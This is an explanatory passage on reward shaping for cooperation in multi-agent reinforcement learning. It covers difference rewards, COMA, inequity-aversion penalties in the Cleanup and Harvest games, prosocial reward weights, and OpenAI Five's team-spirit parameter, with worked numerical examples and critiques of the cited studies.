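The difference reward becomes a penalty when an agent's presence lowers the team reward. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a beach with five sections and 100 agents. A section with x agents has a total enjoyment of x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at 7 agents, and the team reward is the sum over the sections. If the default is that the agent is absent, the terms for the other sections cancel, so the difference reward is the enjoyment of the agent's own section minus what it would be with one agent fewer. The formula gives the following values.

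| Agents in the section | Enjoyment of the section | Difference reward of each agent there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 2.259 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 2.575 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 2.551 | −0.024 |
| 20 | 1.149 | −0.110 |
| 72 | 0.002 | −0.0003 |

If each agent's reward is the enjoyment of its own section, the eighth agent to arrive gets 2.551 and has an incentive to stay. Agents leave crowded sections for emptier ones until there are 20 in each, which gives a total of about 5.7. The best arrangement has 7 agents in each of four sections and the remaining 72 in the fifth, for a total of 10.3. Difference rewards keep that arrangement stable, because each of the 72 loses only 0.0003 by staying but would lose 0.024 by becoming the eighth agent in another section. The designer does not have to tune this penalty, because it follows from G and scales in proportion to the payoffs.

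In the experiments, each agent observed only which section it was in and could stay or move to a neighbouring one. When the agents made a single move per episode, those that learned from their own section's enjoyment did worst. The team reward gave significantly better results, and difference rewards gave even better ones.

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. The first adds a potential-based term to the difference reward. In the beach problem, they assigned each agent a section where its potential was 10, with assignments close to the best arrangement. The agents converged 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone, though this potential nearly gives them the answer. A poor potential, which favoured any moderately overcrowded section, lowered the final result. Even so, the agents did about as well as agents given the team reward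 and the best hand-made potential.

The other combination needs no such hints, because it keeps the team reward and uses the counterfactual, the team's result without the agent, as the agent's potential. An agent then gets extra reward when the rest of the team is doing better than it was a step earlier. This method outperformed the plain team reward, and when episodes lasted five steps it also outperformed the team reward with a hand-made potential.

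In their second task, four agents on a grid had to observe four points near the corners, one worth 5 and the others 1. Only the best observation of each point counted. Agents rewarded for their own observations did as well as agents with difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid, and significantly better on a 100-by-100 grid. The agents rarely got in one another's way, so an agent's own reward was already a clear signal. A difference reward can be less informative here, because two agents that observe the same point equally well each get 0 for it. On the large grid, adding a potential that encouraged agents to leave the centre raised the performance of difference rewards by 196 percent, and this combination performed best of all the methods.

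### Choosing the default

Wolpert and Tumer found that the default affects how well agents learn. In their experiments, players chose which nights of the week to visit a bar, and an evening was worth less if too few or too many came. They compared three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and a fictional average of a player's options, in which the player partly attends each night. When each player chose one night, the average default quickly led to the best possible result, and staying at home to a fairly good one. Attending every night worked badly except when players had to choose six nights out of seven, which made the default close to their actual behaviour. The team reward worked adequately in small groups but fell behind as the groups grew.

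With the average default, a player's reward reflects how its choice compares with the alternatives. If the default is unlike anything the player does, the reward also depends on attendance on nights when the player was absent, which adds back the noise that the subtraction was meant to remove.

The average default also requires more information, since a player needs to know the attendance on all seven nights. When the default is staying at home, the player needs the attendance only for the nights it went, because the other nights cancel out. More generally, difference rewards require calculating G for a situation that never occurred, which takes a formula, a simulator or a learned estimate.

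The match between Dᵢ and G is exact for a single decision but can fail over a sequence. At each step, Devlin and colleagues subtract what the team would have earned at that step without the agent, leaving everyone else where they are. Suppose a robot stops in a doorway, which earns the team 0.1 but delays a teammate who would have earned 1 at the next step. At that next step the teammate is late whether or not the calculation includes the robot, so the robot's difference reward is 0. Over the two steps the robot gets 0.1 for blocking the door and 0 for keeping clear, although blocking lowers the team's total by 0.9. Devlin and colleagues accept that difference rewards may change the Nash equilibria, and recommend the counterfactual potential to designers who need the equilibria unchanged.

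### COMA moves the comparison into the learning update

Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, leave the reward as it is and make the comparison when the agents update their policies. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a critic to estimate the return Q(s, a) from the full state and all agents' actions. The agents do not need the critic once training is over. Each agent's update uses

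Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

where the sum runs over the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, each weighted by its current probability πᵢ(a′ᵢ). In the public goods game, a player who contributes 90 percent of the time adds 1.8 to the total on average. Contributing therefore scores 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and keeping scores −1.8, so the update makes contributing more likely. Since Q covers future rewards, an accurate critic would also count the delay in the doorway.

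Wolpert and Tumer had derived a reward of nearly the same form, the Aristocrat Utility, and found it awkward to use because it depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change as the agent learns from it. COMA avoids this problem because it uses the average only as a baseline in the update. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action taken leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates less noisy.

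COMA's critic is hard to learn because it has to estimate the value of combinations of actions that the agents may rarely try. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* by taking differences of the reward function directly. Where the reward function is unknown, they train a network to estimate it. The reward is easier to learn than Q because its value for a given state and set of actions stays the same while the agents' policies change.

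### Leaving a neighbour its best move

Robots crossing a crowded grid mostly obstruct those close to them, so a designer may not need a counterfactual for the whole team. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, combine an agent's own reward with the best reward that each neighbour could still obtain:

r̃ᵢ = (1 − α) rᵢ + α · average over neighbours j of [max rⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

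The maximum is over the neighbour's five possible actions aⱼ, given the action aᵢ the agent has taken. Neighbours are agents at most two grid steps away, and α sets how much they count.

Their reward scheme gives −0.070 for a step towards the goal and −0.075 for stepping away from it or waiting anywhere other than the goal. Suppose that going up and going right both bring an agent closer to its goal, but going up blocks its neighbour's only useful move. With α at 0.5, going right gives −0.0700 and going up gives −0.0725, so the agent learns to go right.

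The neighbour's best obtainable reward depends only on the situation and the agent's own action, so the agent is penalised only for options that it closes off. Using the neighbour's actual reward would make the signal noisier, because a neighbour that walked into a wall by mistake would lower the agent's reward too. Considering neighbours one at a time also saves computation, since four neighbours require checking 20 cases instead of 625. However, a neighbour may not take the good move left open to it, and its best move may conflict with another neighbour's.

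Song and colleagues prove that with α at 0.5 the agent's best policy also serves the others. The proof relies on treating all other agents as a single, fully coordinated agent, and it assumes that no agent reaches a goal during the interaction and that every move carries the same penalty. In practice they tuned α by trial to 0.1675.

Song and colleagues added the term to DHC, an existing method in which agents communicate with those nearby, and tested each setting on 200 cases with obstacles covering 30 percent of the grid. The average number of steps fell from 179.7 to 151.0 on a 40-by-40 grid with 64 agents, and from 213.8 to 193.5 on an 80-by-80 grid with 128 agents. The success rate rose by more than 20 percent in both. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new term, because they also adjusted the basic rewards slightly and fine-tuned their policy over several rounds.

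### Estimating contributions without a formula

If each agent could learn a useful shaping term from its own observations, nobody would have to compute a counterfactual. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested whether agents can do this on a task where three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent used its own small network to add a learned reward, with a weight of 1, to its existing reward. Akella compared this design with independent PPO and MAPPO, a related method whose critic sees the whole state during training. Akella trained each method for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, with three random seeds.

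| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shaping, separate for each agent | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The learned rewards did not improve on independent PPO, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Akella concludes that cooperation of this kind needs centralised training, but the comparison with MAPPO is too unclear to support that. The environment reward is a sum of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can never exceed zero. MAPPO's score is above zero, so it must include some hand-made bonus, and the text and the table of settings differ on which methods received it. Akella attributes the failure to the agents not knowing one another's positions, but their observations include the other agents' relative positions. The result is negative for one network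 design on one task with three agents, and Akella acknowledges these limits.

*MARS-RA* instead gets its estimates from a large multimodal model. At each training step, the model receives a description of the task and two robots' camera images, and judges which robot is contributing more to the team. It judges every pair in both orders, because such models can favour whichever option comes first. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, converts these judgements into scores, which become the robots' potentials. With two robots, if the multimodal model picks one of them in three comparisons out of four, the potentials are 0.75 and 0.25.

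The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks in which robots run out of battery, drop out and later return. The final success rates were about 52 percent for two robots passing through a doorway, 68 percent for three herding sheep and 46 percent for four collecting balls. All the competing methods stayed below 50 percent on every task, and COMA learned no meaningful cooperation. Asking the model for a numerical score for each robot, instead of comparisons, made learning less stable and results worse overall. Two physical robots trained in simulation passed through a real doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 runs.

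The judge model bases its verdicts on what the robots see and does not work out the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without one of them. The two strongest models agreed with the benchmark's own detailed reward in just over 70 percent of comparisons, and most errors occurred when all the robots were facing a wall. More comparisons average out random errors, but the accompanying proof shows only that the scores approach the model's own preferences. The scores would match the Shapley value, an agent's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble, only if the model already judged by that standard. In the crate example, the Shapley value is 4 for each robot, which does add up to the team's 8.

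## Inequity-aversion penalties in the Cleanup and Harvest games

An inequity-aversion penalty lowers an agent's reward when it receives more or less than the other agents. Unlike a difference reward, it requires only the rewards the agents actually received. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 as a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes and colleagues turned it into a training reward and tested it in Cleanup and Harvest, two games that many later studies have reused.

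### Cleaning a river and sparing an orchard

In both games, five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. At every step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing at 40 percent. Each episode begins just past that level, so no agent can earn anything until someone cleans the river. An agent cleans by firing a beam at the waste, which earns it nothing and keeps it away from the apples while agents in the field collect them.

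Harvest has no river, and its apples regrow much as they do in the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues. The probability per step that an apple regrows on an empty cell is 0 if there are no apples within two cells, 0.005 if there is one, 0.02 if there are two and 0.05 if there are three or more. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Agents in both games can also fine one another with a beam. A hit reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss reduces neither. The beam does not remove its target from play, unlike the one in Perolat and colleagues' game.

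### The penalty and its running totals

For a single round with N players, Fehr and Schmidt's utility is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far player i is behind each of the others, and the second adds up how far it is ahead. Researchers call α the envy weight and β the guilt weight, although both are numbers in a reward function. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people.

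The formula doesn't work step by step in a longer game, because agents collect apples at different moments. Two agents with equal earnings would take turns being ahead and behind. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

eᵢ ← γλeᵢ + rᵢ

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. Each agent also observes everyone's running total.

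The best results came with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05. The guilt penalty is small at each step but repeats until the agent's lead has faded. Suppose that γλ is 0.95 and that one apple puts an agent ahead of all the others. The lead is 1 at first, then 0.95, then about 0.90, and these values add up to 20. At a β of 0.05, the total guilt penalty from that apple is 1, equal to the reward for the apple. The envy penalty acts faster: with five agents, an agent that falls one apple behind a single other agent immediately loses 1.25, more than it loses by sending a fine.

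### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained the agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of each agent in parallel. Without a penalty, the agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return rose well above that of ordinary A3C agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this produces apples for the others, and it learns this quickly through trial and error. The envy term had no such benefit, because it gives agents a reason to fine those who are ahead, and a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

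In Harvest, the guilt term produced only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the signal is too noisy because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes rapidly. The envy term worked much better, and one agent with it was enough. That agent fined those who harvested too fast, and the group learned to leave apples standing. But the fines cancelled much of the gain, because each one lowers the group's total reward by as much as 51 apples raise it. The method therefore looks considerably better when measured by apples eaten than by collective return, which includes the fines.

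Hughes and colleagues also tested the guilt and envy terms separately in smaller experiments. They put two agents in separate rooms, where each could affect the other only by pressing a button. Agents with the guilt term often gave apples to a poorer neighbour, even when the apples came from their own supply. In another version, the poorer agent could remove the richer agent's uncollected apples, and agents with the envy term did so even though they gained no apples by it. Ordinary A3C agents never pressed the button in any version.

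When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. An immediate penalty arrives while the agent is still overharvesting, or while it is eating apples that others' cleaning produced. Without it, an agent that strips a patch would have to connect that choice with a shortage many steps later, which reinforcement learning does poorly.

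### Why guilt can maintain cooperation without starting it

In the five-player public goods game, a player who keeps its unit ends up 1 ahead of every contributor and level with everyone else who keeps. If k of the four others contribute, its guilt is βk/4. Keeping earns it 0.4 more than contributing, so contributing is better only when βk/4 exceeds 0.4. The table leaves out envy.

| Other players who contribute | Guilt from keeping | Contributing is better if β exceeds |
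|---|---|---|
| 4 | β | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75β | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50β | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25β | 1.60 |
| 0 | 0 | no value is enough |

With β above 0.4, full contribution is an equilibrium. Universal free-riding is also an equilibrium, however large β is, because a player who keeps its unit when everyone else does is not ahead of anyone. The fixed penalty of 0.5 removed the free-riding equilibrium. One advantage of guilt over the fixed penalty is that its threshold stays at 0.4 even if every payoff becomes ten times larger, because a player's lead and its private gain grow by the same factor.

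Which equilibrium the players reach depends on how they start. If each of the others contributes with probability q, the average guilt from keeping is βq, so contributing is better only when q exceeds 0.4/β, which is 0.8 when β is 0.5. Learners that start by choosing at random contribute half the time, so they would drift towards free-riding. Hughes and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Early learning in Cleanup happens to produce several agents that clean, and guilt can then keep them cleaning, whereas early learning in Harvest produces agents that all overharvest.

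The table also shows why agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit. Suppose four players have a β of 0.5 and the fifth has no guilt and always keeps its unit. Each of the four sees at most three others contributing, so its guilt from keeping is at most 0.375, less than the 0.4 it would gain. All four do better by keeping too, so a single holdout ends the cooperation. With a β of 0.6, cooperation would survive one holdout but not two. Similarly, guilt helped in Cleanup only when a large share of the group had it.

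For two players, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives the utilities from the four standard payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator gives a utility of (1 − β)T + βS, and cooperating with a defector gives (1 + α)S − αT. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where T is 4 and S is 0, this changes greed from 1 to 1 − 4β and fear from 1 to 1 + 4α. A β above 0.25 makes greed negative and turns the game into a Stag Hunt, which has two equilibria, while envy (α) only makes cooperation riskier.

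Envy can therefore help only if agents have some way to punish. Suppose that four players contribute, one keeps its unit, and a contributor can give up 0.1 to fine the free-rider 1. For a contributor with an α of 5, the free-rider's lead of 1 produces an envy penalty of 1.25. After the fine, the contributor is 0.1 behind each of the other four players, so its envy penalty falls by 0.75 to 0.5. The free-rider is left with 2.4 instead of 3.4, less than the 3.0 it would get by contributing, so it has a reason to contribute. But the fine also lowers the group total from 13 to 11.9, and the group loses another 1.1 each time the threat fails to deter free-riding and a contributor imposes the fine.

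### How the method fared in later tests

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) gives agents extra reward for actions that change what other agents do. One version computes this influence directly from the other agents' policies. In another, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and uses the predictions to estimate its influence. The paper compares the collective rewards from this method with those from inequity aversion.

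| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C without shaping | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, computed from others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion tripled the reward in Cleanup and raised it by about 55 percent in Harvest. Each version of the influence reward scored higher than inequity aversion in one game and lower in the other. Jaques and colleagues took the inequity-aversion scores from Hughes and colleagues rather than rerunning the method, so differences in setup may explain part of the gaps. Like Hughes and colleagues, they also dropped Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a group with one fewer harvester depletes the orchard more slowly and scores higher for reasons unrelated to the reward method.

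A recent retest was less favourable. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, rebuilt the agent with PPO and let every agent see the whole map. In Cleanup with five agents, a strong guilt weight made the agents stop eating apples. Under the penalty formula, an agent ahead of everyone keeps only 1 − β of each extra unit it earns, and running totals multiply the effect of β, so beyond a certain weight each apple lowers the agent's return. If nobody eats, nobody is ahead, and the penalty is zero. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had to use a weak guilt weight.

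In their Harvest game, which had seven agents, the final collective return was −1,935. Even if the agents ate nothing, a loss that large would take about 38 successful fines per episode. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Hughes and colleagues had found that fines wasted much of the gain in Harvest, but in this setup the fines left the group far worse off than if it had done nothing.

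Mohamed and colleagues argue that comparing only past earnings is misleading. An agent that has just cleaned the river appears to be behind, although apples are about to grow for it, and an agent that has just eaten appears to be ahead. They propose that each agent add to every agent's past earnings an estimate of what that agent can expect to earn from its current position. Because agents cannot see one another's rewards, each learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes happening to the others.

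With these changes, each of the five agents in Cleanup ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The average return was about 270, and the lowest individual return was more than twice as high as in the version with true rewards. The comparison changes two things at once, but Mohamed and colleagues' explanation suggests that the look-ahead caused the difference. When agents saw only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original games, cooperation collapsed. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents with access to the true rewards destroyed their cooperation too.

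All these experiments gave the agents equal abilities and, in most cases, equal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents differ. In one example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first serves 1 year and the second serves 6. The envy term penalises the second prisoner for this gap of 5, although the first has done nothing wrong. If the second defects instead, the second serves 5 years and the first serves 3, which narrows the gap to 2, so the penalty adds to the incentive to defect.

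Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's running total between its own lowest and highest values so far before comparing agents. In the prison example, scaling by each prisoner's full range of sentences gives both a score of 0.67 for mutual cooperation. They also weight the social term by agent, so that those with more influence on the environment face a higher standard, and replace global information with local feedback. They report that cooperation emerged faster than with existing methods in asymmetric versions of the games. But scaling by experience has its own weakness, because an agent that has never held more than one apple scores as high with that apple as another does at its peak of fifty.

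### Diminishing rewards need only an agent's own history

Inequity aversion requires each agent to know or estimate what the others earn. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, avoid this by making an agent's rewards worth less when it has recently earned a lot:

r̃ᵢ = rᵢ · F(Iᵢ)

Iᵢ is the agent's own total reward over the last few steps, and F is a function that falls as this total rises. In the version they recommend, a reward counts in full until the recent total reaches a threshold τ and counts for nothing after that. They also tried an exponential decline, e^(−I/τ), and a version that gives −1 above the threshold.

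The experiments used pairs of Q-learning agents collecting apples on a five-by-five grid, where the stronger agent could move twice as fast as the weaker one. With diminishing rewards, the stronger agent left more apples for the weaker one but still collected more itself, as intended. A hunting game and a version with three agents gave similar results. When apples were scarce, the stronger agent rarely reached the threshold, so the method changed little. The total number of apples collected also tended to fall, because new apples appeared only some time after an agent had picked the old ones.

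In a social dilemma, an agent's own history doesn't show whether it earns a lot because it free-rides or because everybody cooperates, so this method treats the two cases alike. Suppose the public goods game repeats and each payoff is multiplied by e^(−I), where I is the player's payoff in the previous round. When everyone contributes, each payoff of 3 becomes 3e⁻³, or about 0.15. When nobody does, each payoff of 1 becomes e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the shaped reward is higher in the worse outcome. A larger τ would correct this case, but the designer would have to know roughly what agents earn when they cooperate. The method also gives an agent no reason to clean a river, since the agent can avoid excess income just as well by standing still.

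### Combining fairness with concern for others' rewards

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both motives into one formula. The paper has a 2022 conference date but appeared as a preprint only in July 2026. Where all returns are positive, an agent learns from

u = (Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Rⱼ is agent j's future return, wⱼ is the weight on that agent, and ρ controls fairness. At a ρ of 1, the utility is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values penalise unequal returns more. Suppose an agent gives its own return a weight of 0.3 and its partner's 0.7. If each earns 10, the agent's utility is 10 for any ρ. If the agent earns 20 and its partner earns nothing, the agent's utility is 6 at a ρ of 1 but only about 0.05 at a ρ of 0.2.

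The formula never rewards an agent for lowering anyone's return, including its own. Agents therefore have no incentive to stop eating, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents did, or to give up reward to fine others out of envy. Wei and colleagues confirm that their agents rarely punished free-riders, and list this as a limitation because punishment helps maintain cooperation among people.

The experiments tested the method on Cleanup with two agents, a cleaning beam that failed half the time, and ten training runs. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. In the table, 1 means the agents split the rewards or the cleaning equally, and 0 means one agent got all the reward or did all the cleaning.

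| Method | Group reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs with two cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Average reward shared by both | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |

Inequity aversion made the rewards more equal mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the cleaner, and it did little to increase cleaning. With a reliable beam, the combined method produced two cleaners in six of ten runs, while inequity aversion did so in three. In Harvest, the group reward per step was 0.72 with the combined method, 0.58 with a shared reward, 0.49 with separate rewards and 0.43 with inequity aversion, but each figure comes from a single random seed.

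The main comparisons used only two agents, so they don't show whether the method would still work with free-riders in a larger group. The inequity-aversion baseline may also be weaker than the original, because Wei and colleagues describe it as comparing rewards at the previous time step. Taken literally, that would leave out the original's running totals.

In separate tests of the two parameters in Cleanup, putting more weight on the partner's return increased cleaning, while lowering ρ spread the cleaning and the rewards more evenly without adding to the total work. In a five-agent Harvest, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. The results suggest that much of the gain comes from concern for others' rewards, which designers can also add without a fairness term.

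### A guilt weight taken from human data

Designers usually find α and β by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to measure such a weight in people. They used existing data on 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. The participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

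The estimate, 1.118, was used as the penalty weight for two PPO agents playing a similar game. The agents took turns choosing for both of them over 20 rounds. If the choosing agent took the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, the penalty was the weight times the shortfall. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term, this penalty applies when the choosing agent causes a loss, even if it ends up no better off than its partner.

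| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Group return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 |

The calibrated weight came closest to human behaviour, since people chose the safe option 48.4 percent of the time when their choice also affected a partner. But the estimate of that weight is very imprecise. Its standard error was 7.39, so a 95 percent interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes every value in the table. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption.

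The units also differ, because the regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome while the training penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoff. There is no reason to expect the same number to suit both. The share of safe choices rises with the weight across the table, so a designer could have matched people's choices by raising the weight a little above 1. Each condition used only one training seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 is due to chance.

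The group return was highest with no guilt. Mehta and Shah do not make clear whether this return includes the penalty, which averaged 2.9 per episode at the calibrated weight. They aimed to reproduce human choices, which does not require a higher team reward in this game because a risky choice is not necessarily selfish. When the lottery's average reward is higher than the safe option's, choosing the lottery benefits both players, and a penalty for its bad outcomes can steer agents away from it.

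## Rewarding agents for what others receive

If a designer adds a share of the other agents' rewards to an agent's own, the agent loses reward whenever it harms them. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden actions or decide what counts as a fair split. The agent learns from

r̃ᵢ = rᵢ + w Σⱼ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents and w is the weight on their rewards. With w at 0 the agent is selfish, and with w at 1 it learns from the team reward.

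In the five-player public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the other four players' combined payoff by 2.4. With a weight of w on the others' payoffs, contributing increases the player's reward when 2.4w exceeds 0.4, or when w is above 1/6. This condition is the same however many of the others contribute, so above the threshold universal free-riding is no longer an equilibrium, which no guilt weight could achieve. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. In a group of n players the threshold is (n − 3)/(3(n − 1)), which is about 0.26 for ten players and never exceeds 1/3.

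Players with such a weight keep cooperating when someone takes advantage of them. Suppose four players have a w of 0.2 and the fifth has a w of 0 and keeps its unit. The four still do better by contributing, although the free-rider earns 1 more than each of them. Among players with a guilt weight of 0.5, a single holdout was enough to end cooperation.

### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

A designer may control only one of the agents in a game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, examined whether changing that agent's reward is enough. For two players, they use

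uᵢ = (1 − α)rᵢ + αrⱼ

An α of 0 makes the agent selfish, and an α of 0.5 gives both players' rewards equal weight. The experiments go no higher than 0.5 because above that, an agent may give up more reward than its partner gains.

In their version of the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 2 each, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. The stag gores a player who hunts alone, for a payoff of, say, −2. A selfish player then does better by hunting only if its partner is more than 75 percent likely to hunt. A player with an α of 0.5 values the average of the two players' payoffs. If only one of them hunts, the outcome is worth −0.5 to this player, whether it is the hunter or the forager, and the required probability falls to 37.5 percent.

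If both players start out expecting the other to hunt half the time, the prosocial one hunts and the selfish one forages. Each then revises its estimate based on what the other does, so the selfish player may start hunting, unless the prosocial player gives up first. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's α enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. In their simulations with policy-gradient learners, making one player prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent also earns more once both hunt, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's reward can benefit from making it prosocial.

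A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. In a five-player star network, where a central agent plays with four others who don't play with one another, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, making one agent prosocial made little difference.

In a third game, each player chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Coordination remained poor even when all five players were prosocial and the multiple was high. Effort above the group's lowest raises nobody's payoff, so a share in the others' rewards gives a player no extra reason to make that effort.

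Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid. In one game, plants were worth 1 point and a stag moved towards the nearest agent. An agent that met the stag alone lost points, while two that met it together got 5 each. They called another game Harvest, but it isn't the orchard game described earlier. In this game, picking a young plant gave the picker 1 point, and waiting until it ripened gave both agents 2 points.

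Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in the stag game. Agents that move at random in Harvest often come across ripe plants, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the stag game, an exploring agent usually runs into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Making both agents prosocial worked better because each then had a reason to join a partner who was facing the stag.

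### Raising team spirit during training

OpenAI used a sharing parameter in OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In this video game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight each other. Heroes on the same team share the goal of winning, so they start with no conflict of interest. But wins are rare events to learn from, so the developers added rewards for smaller achievements. Some of these went only to the hero responsible, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained. Such individual rewards could make a hero put its own income before the team's success.

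Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a parameter called team spirit, τ, mixes a hero's reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

When τ is 0, each hero learns only from its own reward, and when τ is 1, all five receive the average. In the public goods game, contributing would increase the reward a player learns from at any τ above 0.5, which corresponds to a w above 1/6.

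The developers wanted heroes to act for the whole team, which requires a τ of 1, but they started with a lower value because it makes individual skills easier to learn. If a move raises a hero's own reward by 1, the reward the hero learns from rises by 1 − 0.8τ, which is 1 at a τ of 0, 0.76 at 0.3 and 0.2 at 1. Each teammate's successes and mistakes also affect that reward, with a weight of τ/5. At a τ of 1, they count as much as the hero's own, so the learning signal is as noisy as a shared reward.

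During the original ten months of training, the developers raised τ from 0.3 to 1. When they later retrained the system from scratch, they raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8 over one or two days, starting on day 13. This second run reached the skill of the first before a planned increase in τ to 1.

Short experiments support starting with a low τ. Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. Agents with a τ of 0 were the fastest to reach ratings below 125, while those with a τ of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected a τ of 1 to be best later on, but these experiments covered only early training, so they don't show how much raising τ later contributed to the final result.

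The developers also tried drawing τ at random from four values for each game, hoping that the heroes would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. They soon dropped the idea because it didn't seem to help.

In the second run, the heroes' skill unexpectedly declined as they began to use a valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then take. In the first run, the developers had added this item only after τ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item's changes of owner made rewards too variable to predict, and that the higher τ had prevented this in the first run, but they did not test the explanation.

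### Social value orientation as a target angle

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. They represent it as an angle, with a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and others' outcomes on the vertical axis. An individualist is at 0°, a prosocial person at 45° and an altruist at 90°. Negative angles describe competitive people, who prefer others to do badly.

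McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle θ* and penalised it for departing from that target:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

Here w is the weight of the penalty. Rewards are smoothed totals, as in inequity aversion.

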